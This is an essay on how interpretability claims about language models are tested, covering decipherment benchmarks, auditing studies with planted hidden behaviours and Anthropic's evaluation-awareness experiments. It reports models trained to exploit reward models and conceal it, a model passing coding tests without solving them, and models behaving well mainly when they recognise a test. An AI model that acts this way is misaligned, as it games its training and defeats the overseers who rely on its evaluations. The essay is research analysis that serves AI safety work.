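Suppose a researcher adds a direction to a model's activations and the model starts giving false answers. The direction might represent deception, but it might also represent fiction, so that the model treats the question as part of a story, or hesitation, so that the model becomes unsure and guesses wrong. The result is therefore not enough to label the direction "deception", even if the change travels along a pathway that the model normally uses.

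Such mixtures arise easily, because researchers often find a steering direction by subtracting the average activation on one set of texts from the average on another. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, the first tracking deception and the second tracking fiction. If most of the lies came from short stories, honest answers might average (1, 0) and lies (4, 3). The difference is (3, 3), so steering with it raises the fiction number as much as the deception number.

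*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to explain what different kinds of evidence support. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can also say that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

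Joshi and colleagues compare the problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't help, but bringing a magnet close will. To choose between labels, a researcher similarly needs tests on which the labels disagree. For the supposed deception direction, these might include:

| Test | Deception | Fiction | Hesitation |
|---|---|---|---|
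| Is the direction active in a story in which nobody lies? | No | Yes | No |
| Is it active when the model honestly says it isn't sure? | No | No | Yes |
| Does ablating it stop the model from lying when it has been told to? | Yes | No | No |
| Does adding it make the model hedge answers that are still correct? | No | No | Yes |

The first two tests only require watching the direction, while the last two require changing it. If the results don't fit any one column, the direction may well be a mixture, and the researcher should try to separate its parts before naming it.

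## Can the methods be tested where the answer is known?

Researchers can test a method of interpretation even when nobody can check its reading of an unknown system. They run the method on a system that people already understand, withhold the answer, and compare the two afterwards. This shows how often the method finds a meaning that is there. They can also run it on scrambled seal inscriptions or random networks to see how often it finds meaning where there is none.

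### Deciphering Ugaritic again

Archaeologists found the first Ugaritic tablets in Syria in the late 1920s, and scholars had deciphered them by 1932. The script is an alphabet of 30 cuneiform letters, and the language is related to Hebrew. Hans Bauer, a German cryptographer and Semitic scholar, identified the first two letters by comparing prefixes and suffixes with Hebrew ones. He then made a lucky guess that a word on an axe meant "axe".

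Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010), in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, wrote a program to repeat this work. They explain the idea with an invented script that writes English in digits. The three surviving words are 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two start with 152 and end in 34 and 5. English verbs often end in "-ed" and "-s", so 3 may be e, 4 may be d and 5 may be s. The third word then reads "des?", which is probably "desk", so 2 is k. The other two become "?sked" and "?sks", so 1 is a.

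The program weighs such guesses by probability, using 7,386 different Ugaritic words and a lexicon from the Hebrew Bible. It matched 29 of the 30 letters correctly and found the right Hebrew cognate (a word with the same ancestor) for 60 per cent of the Ugaritic words that have one. An older method, which treated Ugaritic as a simple substitution cipher, matched 22 letters and found 29 per cent of the cognates.

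Snyder and colleagues could identify Hebrew cognates for only 2,155 of the Ugaritic words. Sixty per cent of those is about 1,300 words, or 18 per cent of the vocabulary. Finding a word's cognate also isn't enough to translate it, because cognates can differ in meaning, as the English "gift" and its German cognate, which means "poison", do. According to the blog PaleoJudaica (2010), a cognate only narrows the range of guesswork, and the program ignores usage and context.

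### Linear B without Ventris

In *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019) used a neural network for the same task. They raised the Ugaritic score to 65.9 per cent, and were the first to try automatic decipherment on Linear B. Their program received 919 Linear B words and the 919 Greek equivalents, without the correct pairings, and matched 84.7 per cent correctly. In a harder test, the Greek list contained only 455 names of people, gods and places, so about half the Linear B words had no match in it. The program found 67.3 per cent of the pairs.

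Ventris had much less to work with. He had no list of the Greek words on the tablets, and at first he didn't think the language was Greek.

The program's design also helped. It assumes, for example, that related words keep their sounds in the same order and that each word usually has one counterpart. When Luo and colleagues removed three parts of the design one at a time, accuracy on Ugaritic fell to 0, 0 and 8.6 per cent. Such assumptions are fair because a decipherer could also make them about an unread script, but they are useful only if somebody has already found a related language.

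Tamburini (2025), in *On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts relying on combinatorial optimisation*, reran the 2019 program without information that a real decipherer would lack, such as how many cognates to expect. He also wrote a program of his own. It starts with random matches between signs and repeatedly swaps two of them. It keeps every swap that brings the two vocabularies closer together, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a poor solution. These are the percentages of cognates that each program identified, with Tamburini's figures averaged over four runs:

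| Test | 2019 program, as first reported | 2019 program, rerun | Tamburini's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic and Hebrew, all words paired | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| Linear B and Greek, all words paired | 84.7 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
| Linear B and Greek names | 67.3 | 67.9 | 83.4 |
| Luwian and Hittite, some words unpaired | Not tested | 18.2 | 47.5 |

Tamburini suspects that the original figures were the best of many restarts. A researcher who has the answers can restart a program until it scores well against them, which a decipherer can't do. Luo and colleagues say that for Linear B they chose between restarts by the program's own measure of fit. That would be legitimate, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

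His own program also seems to have had some help, because it received the known words already grouped into the sets of possible cognates listed in the test data. Nobody could supply those groups for an unread language. The 2019 program in the last row still had to be given the number of cognates before it produced sensible results.

### From Gothic to Iberian

In *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) tried to decipher texts with few or no gaps between words, without assuming that the known language was a close relative. They tested their program on Gothic with no word breaks, and counted a match as correct if the right word was among the program's ten best guesses. Without information about the sounds of the Gothic letters, the program scored 82 per cent with Proto-Germanic as the known language, 21 per cent with Old Norse and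 5 per cent with Old English.

The 82 per cent score is inflated because the "known" language, Proto-Germanic, was reconstructed partly from the "lost" one, Gothic. Proto-Germanic left no texts of its own that could supply a vocabulary, so linguists had to infer it from its descendants. The lower scores better indicate how the method would perform with a related language that scholars knew independently.

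The researchers also measured how much of a text the program could match to each known language, and how confidently. This measure identified the right language family for both Gothic and Ugaritic. They then tried it on Iberian, a language of ancient Spain whose texts scholars can largely pronounce but not understand. Basque scored slightly higher than the other languages, but none clearly stood out. This result agrees with the prevailing view that Iberian has no established relatives.

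The earlier tests make the Iberian result more informative, because the program had detected relatives when they existed. But those relatives were fairly close, and the program might well miss a language related to Iberian only as distantly as Hindi is to English.

Most open cases also differ from the test cases in a more basic way, which is that their language is unknown. Braović and colleagues use a 1975 scheme that sorts decipherments by whether the language and the script are known. Re-deciphering Linear B with a Greek word list involves a known language in an unknown script. Linear A is an unknown language in a known script, and for Cretan hieroglyphs both are unknown, which may make decipherment impossible. There is also little text to work with. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Codes AI Can't Crack*, the known inscriptions in such scripts number in the thousands or sometimes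 only the hundreds. Tamburini adds that many are damaged, and that nobody can be sure the two word lists share any cognates. He sees the programs as a source of promising matches for experts to follow up, which seems about right.

Large language models raise a further difficulty, because their training data probably includes accounts of how Linear B was deciphered. If Claude produced a correct decipherment today, it might only be reproducing Ventris's solution. A fair test would need a newly invented script, or a real one deciphered after the model was trained.

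### From human speech to whale codas

There is no known animal language to test the methods on, so the closest substitute is human speech. *Approaching an unknown communication system by latent space exploration and causal inference* (Beguš, Leban and Gero, 2026) uses human speech to support a method for finding properties of sperm whale codas that might carry meaning.

Beguš and colleagues trained three networks together on 2,209 codas of five common types. The first, a generator, turns 100 numbers into sound. Ninety-five of these numbers are random noise, and the other five are a code, each of them 0 or 1 during training. The second network is trained to distinguish the generator's codas from real ones, and the third to recover the code from the sound alone. The generator therefore does well only if its codas sound real and also differ in ways that reveal the code. Because the code is so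 small, Beguš and colleagues expect the generator to use it for the most important differences between codas.

To find out what a code number controls, the researchers set it to values as high as 12.5 while holding the other four at zero. They did this with 2,500 different sets of noise and measured how the average coda changed. Several code numbers affected the number of clicks within the normal range, but one of them dominated at extreme values, which made its role easier to see. The researchers call this method causal disentanglement with extreme values (CDEV).

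One code number controlled how many clicks a coda had and how regular their timing was. Another controlled the average frequency of the clicks, and a third controlled how much the frequency varied within a coda. The first result was reassuring because biologists already classified codas by the number and timing of clicks. The two frequency properties were new candidates for features that might carry meaning.

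Beguš had earlier trained networks of the same type on recordings of human speech, and they learned to associate code values with words. Some parts of the code also corresponded to smaller units within words. These results support the idea that such a network can pick out units that matter to speakers without anyone labelling them.

It is much weaker support for the claim that whatever the code controls is meaningful. A network trained to make its code recoverable should favour differences that are large and easy to hear. In a collection of spoken words, many of those differences are between words. In whale recordings, they might come from the size of the caller or its distance from the microphone. A good control would be to train the network on speech recorded at widely varying distances from the microphone, and see whether it used part of its code for distance. If it did, a property's appearance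 in the code would be only weak evidence that the property is meaningful.

The whale data provided a further check. The network was trained only on codas of five clicks or fewer, but it produced longer ones at extreme settings. Their clicks were closer together and more evenly spaced, as they are in real long codas. The closer spacing is weaker evidence than the even spacing, because the generator makes clips of fixed length and has to fit more clicks into the same time.

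Beguš and other colleagues then went back to the recordings and in 2025 reported two frequency patterns. Some codas have one frequency peak, which they compare to the vowel "a", and others have two, which they compare to "i". In some codas the peak also rises or falls, as in a diphthong. So the method led them to structure that nobody had described, although largely the same team made the suggestion and confirmed it.

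No one has tested whether whales use these patterns, which would require a playback experiment. Beguš and colleagues say that their experiment establishes causes inside the model, not in whales.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Interpretability researchers can test their methods on a neural network built to run a program they chose. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler assigns each step to a component and records the assignment, so researchers can check an explanation against that record.

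However, the Tracr compiler normally gives each variable its own directions in a network's activations and adds nothing unrelated to the task. A method could do well on these networks and still fail on a trained one, where many features share the same neurons.

Rohan Gupta and colleagues tried to make the test more realistic with InterpBench in 2024. They trained networks to follow known algorithms by repeatedly swapping activations between runs, a technique called patching, and penalising a network if its output didn't change as the algorithm required. They also penalised any effect on the output from components outside the intended circuit. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary models. But this training could favour interpretation methods based on patching, because it teaches the networks to respond correctly to patches. It also discourages the backup mechanisms that make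 real networks hard to explain.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares interpretability methods on four tasks and five models, one from InterpBench and four ordinary language models. Part of the benchmark tests how well each method locates a variable in a model's activations, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, while features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than individual neurons.

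The correct algorithm for the ordinary models is unknown, so the benchmark checks whether patches have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts. DAS has an advantage here because it trains on patches of the same kind, and parasite features can also score highly on such tests. The failure of SAE features to beat neurons is harder to explain away, because neither is trained for the task. If SAEs had divided the activations into more natural units, their features should have scored higher.

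### Looking for a planted behaviour

Auditing exercises test whether investigators can find a tendency that a model conceals, which is closer to what developers need to know. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They also trained it to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it.

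The three successful teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to it. Some of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but the exercise can't show how much these helped, because searching the training data was a powerful alternative. The same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and praise for the work of Anthropic's researchers but not other people's. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 ×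 2 = 56 models.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if another model judged that any of them described it. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
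| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text, using many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Have it write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of its answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steer its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Activation oracles, which describe activations in English, did better, helping with 8 of the 14 behaviours. The five interpretability tools raised the success rate on the easiest models to audit from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but lowered it by more than 3 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

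Some of the failures came from the auditor rather than the tool. One model cheated at programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. An SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better auditor might have learned more from the same features.

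Steering towards honesty failed in a more worrying way, because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have. Sheshadri and colleagues could have mistaken the confessions for evidence of real faults if they hadn't known which faults they had planted.

Because the scoring allows ten guesses, an auditor could sometimes succeed by listing common chatbot faults, such as flattery. A simple control would be to score each list against the behaviours planted in the other models. If a list written about the flattering model also matched many of the other 13 behaviours, its success would be weaker evidence that the auditor had detected the flattery.

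### From planted answers to real ones

A good score on known cases supports a method only if the unknown cases are similar in the ways that matter. Sheshadri and colleagues doubt that their known cases are similar enough. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, whereas a tendency that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. Even among planted behaviours, success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, auditors succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

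Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would have caught such a behaviour 87 per cent of the time, as the best tool did on the easiest models, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. With a detection rate of only 22 per cent, it falls to about 16 per cent. Both results assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. Developers can't tell which detection rate applies to a new model, because they don't know which planted behaviours, if any, resemble its real ones.

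Researchers can also tune a method to its test cases without meaning to. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models. Their main example of SAEs helping comes from one of those 12, a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor identified this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts without an extra tool and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Because the tools were developed partly on this model, the result is weak evidence of how well SAEs would work on a new one. With prompts from the helper model, and without any access to activations, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model.

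Preventing researchers from tuning their methods to the test models is easier than making those models realistic. One group can plant the behaviours, and another can fix its tools, rules and number of guesses before seeing any of the models. Varying how the behaviours are planted helps with realism, since a tool that works on only one kind of planting is probably detecting the planting rather than the behaviour. Failures on known cases are better evidence of how a method will do on unknown ones than successes are. If a method misses a simple planted behaviour, there is little reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a model whose behaviour nobody planned.

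## What should count as confirming a claimed meaning inside a model?

Planted behaviours show how often a method works, but a researcher who finds a new feature still has to decide what to claim about it. Suppose a direction in a model's activations is active on French text, and the researcher writes that the model "represents French". This could mean only that the activations differ between French and English passages. It could also mean that the model uses the difference to predict the next word, or that this direction is the only place where the model encodes the language. Several papers from 2026 try to match claims like these to the evidence they need.

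### From correlation to mechanism

Joshi and colleagues take their distinction between predicting a refusal and causing one from a three-rung ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is observation, and the middle one is intervention, which measures average effects. The top rung concerns single cases, such as whether a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused if its activations had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one, so however accurately a label predicts when a feature is active, its accuracy doesn't show what the feature causes.

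On the top rung, a researcher studying a neural network can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but it is hard to decide what else to hold fixed. If later layers compensate for the change, the result depends on whether the researcher allows them to compensate.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" as causal, and some researchers use "encodes" to mean only that the information is present.

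Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a finer scale with six levels. Here it is applied to the French example:

| Level | What the researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder identifies French text better from the activations than a guess made without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A stated type of decoder does so to a stated accuracy |
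| 3. Identification | The method recovers the direction itself, apart from its sign and scale |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of edits that played no part in forming it |

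A claim can reach a high level without reaching all the lower ones. For example, steering a model along one direction may change the language of its output even if several other directions would work equally well.

A researcher who tries only linear probes can badly underestimate what a network has stored. Suppose a network stores two features, each either 0 or 1, in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is on, and if h is −1, only the second is. A decoder that reads positive and negative values separately goes wrong only when both features are on and cancel out. If each is on 1 per cent of the time, independently, that happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the decoder explains about 99 per cent of the variation in each feature. The best linear probe explains only 50 per cent.

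In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. They give the example of zebra finches, whose singing breaks down at once when researchers suddenly silence one song region of the brain, but recovers when the region is permanently destroyed. The region evidently matters, but the sudden failure comes partly from the shock to other regions that normally receive its signals. Language models are somewhat similar because later components can partly make up for a deleted one, by amounts that vary with the input.

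Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting what should and shouldn't change when it is suppressed. If the French direction sets the output language, suppressing it should produce the same answer in another language. If it represents France as a topic, the answer should stay in French but lose its references to Paris. The next steps are to determine how the components depend on one another and which findings hold up in other training runs. Sometimes the components differ between runs while the overall algorithm stays the same, in which case it is better to make claims about the algorithm.

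### Stating the assumptions

Because a patch can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use, the conclusion depends on an assumption about routes as well as on the score. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, put this as "validation is not identification". They want authors to follow a practice from economics, where a researcher who claims that a policy raised wages has to explain why the comparison is fair. Under their protocol, authors would:

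1. say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim;
2. name the strategy that supports it;
3. list the assumptions it needs;
4. test each main assumption, or say what result would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows why stating assumptions could help. Many claims about SAE features depend on the assumption that an SAE recovers the model's own features. In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers would have known at once which conclusions this result called into question.

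Lin and Liu's evidence that the field neglects assumptions is weaker than it first appears. One of them read ten papers and found no section devoted to assumptions, though six papers discussed them in part. A second audit, with two coders, found no such section in any of 30 papers, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which usually don't show whether a paper has one. They also judged that between 19 and 26 of the 30 offered a performance score where an assumption was needed, depending on how the auditors settled disagreements. Lin and Liu say that their position doesn't depend on these counts.

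Authors might paste in the same list of assumptions every time. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should look for substance. The fourth requirement seems the most useful because it is hard to satisfy by copying.

### Scores with margins of error

Researchers also tend to report the result of an intervention as a single number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as an estimate, like the result of a poll. If a score between 0 and 1 is averaged over n independent tests, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true average lies within

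√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the measured one. For the earlier example of an interchange-intervention accuracy of 85 per cent on 200 pairs of inputs, the margin with δ = 0.05 is 9.6 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 75 to 95 per cent.

This formula assumes that the researcher chose 200 pairs in advance. Many researchers watch the results come in and stop when the results look convincing. A simple version of the formula that allows for stopping at any time doubles the margin at 200 pairs, to 19 points. Asiaee recommends a more elaborate method that gives a smaller margin when scores vary little. On GPT-2, with 2,000 tests, it cut the margin from about 7 points to half a point.

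The choice of tests can matter much more than the margin. Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits, removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer, and checked whether the smaller network responded to internal edits as the original did. The two agreed 99 per cent of the time when each edit swapped about a tenth of the remaining neurons, and 69 per cent of the time when each edit swapped half of them. Neither figure is the single correct measure of faithfulness, so anyone who claims that one network is faithful to another has to state which edits the claim covers.

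A narrow margin of error also does not show that an explanation is the only one. Asiaee tested circuits in GPT-2 that complete a sentence with the right name. A circuit of three attention heads (components that move information between words) restored 96.4 per cent of the normal behaviour, and one of 13 heads restored 97.2 per cent. Both passed a 90 per cent threshold after about 100 tests. Asiaee says that the method estimates a quantity but does not establish whether that quantity captures the causal structure researchers care about.

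### Is it enough that a reading works?

The evidence a claim needs also depends on how the claim will be used. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls for interpretations to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and links each standard to a use. An engineer repairing a known fault needs a claim that a targeted test could disprove. An auditor looking for bad reasoning behind acceptable answers needs a result that recurs in new settings. Anyone trying to anticipate failures needs predictions about untested inputs.

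Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender, and the model produces the masculine *el doctor*. Suppose one neuron causes this output, and that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron could represent "doctor", which would suggest the model is biased, or "male", which wouldn't. Only sentences about female doctors or about men in other jobs can distinguish these interpretations. Until someone tests such sentences, an engineer who alters the neuron to remove bias may be damaging the model's ability to represent gender correctly.

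Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed a more pragmatic approach in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should pick practical tasks on which success would help with an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by the results. This is a strong approach because practical tests can reveal the weaknesses of a method that scores well on internal measures. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline when Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' messages, and the most successful tools in the AuditBench auditing exercise did not use the model's internals.

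Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out mechanisms that would succeed at the task but fail at the real goal. For instance, a "lie detector" that responds to fiction could pass a test based on short stories and then miss a lie in a financial report. They also mention real cases, including edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone reworded the question.

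A pragmatist can answer that the test should then include financial reports. That seems right for every failure somebody has thought of. It also brings the two sides closer than their language suggests, because a sufficiently varied task is itself a way to rule out rival explanations. They still differ over the failures nobody has thought of. Knowing why a detector works helps with those, since it indicates which changes should break it.

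Others doubt that mechanistic interpretability can succeed at all. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, argues that because an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, any explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. It will tend to omit the unusual cases, where risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the track record poor. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking molecules.

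A model's size is a reason to doubt that a paragraph could explain all of it, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one statement about it can be confirmed. Doctors established that smoking causes cancer without a complete account of the lung. The patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer need the same tests as any other feature.

Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Asiaee's method can put an upper limit on the average failure rate over a stated set of inputs, but that rate can be low even when all the failures fall in the rare cases that matter most.

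### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Language models sometimes write that they are being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), released with the model, describes an attempt to measure this effect by examining the model's internals.

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and looked for features that became more active on misalignment tests during the later part of training. Several had labels related to fakery, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The researchers added more features and four directions that they found by subtracting activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They then suppressed each of the 14 directions in turn by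 steering the model against it.

The main test consisted of 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80 per cent of them and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also led it to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9 per cent of the scenarios. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent without steering. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent on a second set of scenarios, about sabotaging research, and stayed at zero on a third, about financial crime.

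| Test | What Anthropic reported | What it did not report |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Labels based on text that activates each feature and on the words it promotes | Scores on held-out text, or on similar text that should leave the feature inactive |
| Prediction of natural behaviour | Four features weakly predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model | The same test on the released model, which rarely kept quiet about being tested |
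| Random directions | Ten random SAE features, which reduced talk of testing less and caused no misbehaviour | Random controls matched in strength to the four contrast directions |
| Intervention | Effects on three sets of scenarios, on 50 automated audits and on the earlier version | The route from the suppressed direction to the behaviour |

This is more thorough than most published work on features, and the random controls are particularly valuable, but there are only ten of them. Under the formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a comparison with ten random directions can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09, even if none of them has any effect. A random feature may also have little to do with the scenarios. A stricter control would suppress features that are just as active on the scenarios but unrelated to testing. One candidate is "business email and professional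 communication", which also became more active on the blackmail scenarios.

A more serious doubt is whether the directions represent only awareness of testing. The "fake or suspicious content" feature promotes words like "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and many of the scenarios involve falsified records or hidden evidence. Suppressing the feature might make the model less alert to wrongdoing without changing its awareness of being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that the directions could combine awareness of testing with something about ethics, but considers this less likely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the features' examples suggest ethics. This argument is more convincing for the prompts than for the "fake or suspicious content" feature.

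An ordinary accounting task could help decide whether to label the feature "suspicion" or "evaluation awareness". If suppressing the feature made the model overlook forged invoices when nothing suggested a test, "suspicion" would be the better label.

The steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning in general. In one scenario the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which Anthropic says is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering.

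### What later studies found

A follow-up from November 2026 suggests that the worry about mixed directions was justified, at least in another model, the open QwQ-32B. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons whose activity changed when the model remarked on being tested, and held thousands of them at the level usual for other text. The remarks almost disappeared, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests.

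Then they repeated the experiment while preserving the part of the neurons' output that lay along a direction linked to refusal. The remarks stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals came back, so about half of the effect on refusal came from disturbing refusal directly. The loss of the remarks explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the effect. The rest might reflect unspoken awareness, but it could also come from disturbing parts of refusal that a single direction doesn't capture.

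Feng and colleagues also tried to measure unspoken awareness with a probe. On prompts where the model hadn't yet begun to reason, changing 30,000 of the chosen neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, while changing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the 1.98 drop might therefore have come from changing that many neurons, regardless of which ones were chosen.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations. Some of the separation could reflect style, because the tests came from standard benchmarks and the conversations from real users. Across prompts, the direction hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than for random directions.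 Yet steering along the direction could make models mention testing more. Anthropic's features had also predicted natural behaviour only weakly, so directions like these seem more useful for changing a model's behaviour than for predicting it.

Anthropic has run similar experiments on newer models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, suppressing such directions made the model more likely to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behaviour so far.

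For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evidence supports a claim about the effects of an intervention, the middle rung of Pearl's ladder. Suppressing certain directions associated with fakery, fiction or testing made the model mention tests less and, in some invented scenarios, misbehave more than suppressing ten random features did. The evidence falls short of level 5 on Shi and colleagues' scale because nobody has shown that the effect works through the claimed pathway. Anthropic's conclusion that the model's good behaviour was "partially conditioned on evaluation awareness" may well be true, but it goes a step further than the experiments show.

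### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

The evidence required for a reading should rise with the harm a mistake would do. Suppose acting on a correct reading brings a benefit b, and acting on a wrong one causes a loss l. Acting is worthwhile only if the probability that the reading is wrong is below b/(b + l). If a feature is used to select conversations for a person to check, the loss might be about as large as the benefit, and a reading with a 40 per cent chance of being wrong would still be worth using. If a reading is the reason for releasing a model, and the loss from a mistake would be 1,000 times the benefit of the release, the probability of error has to be below about 0.1 per cent.

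Showing that a model isn't deceptive also takes a different kind of evidence from detecting deception. A feature that flags deception is useful if the model is often being deceptive when the feature is active. But to conclude from an inactive feature that the model isn't deceptive, a developer has to know that the model can't deceive without activating it, and none of the tests in the table above could establish that. Behavioural tests have a similar problem, because zero failures in 100 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 scenarios without a failure, and the result would apply only to scenarios of the same kind.

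Anthropic drew both a warning and reassurance from its experiment. The evidence was good enough to act on as a warning that tests might make the model look better behaved than it is, and Anthropic called for more realistic tests. But it also took the small effects, and the zero on financial crime, as signs that the model was "genuinely fairly aligned". This inference is weaker, because the 14 directions may cover only part of what the model uses to recognise a test. If so, a model that behaved well only when observed could have produced the same zero. Anthropic itself says that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict what it does in the real world.

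If the standard for confirmation is so high that developers discard imperfect internal evidence, they have to rely on watching what the model does, and evaluation awareness undermines that evidence. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because comments about being tested appeared in the model's output too often for the results to be reliable. In that position, a doubtful reading of the internals is a good reason to run more tests, but not to skip any.
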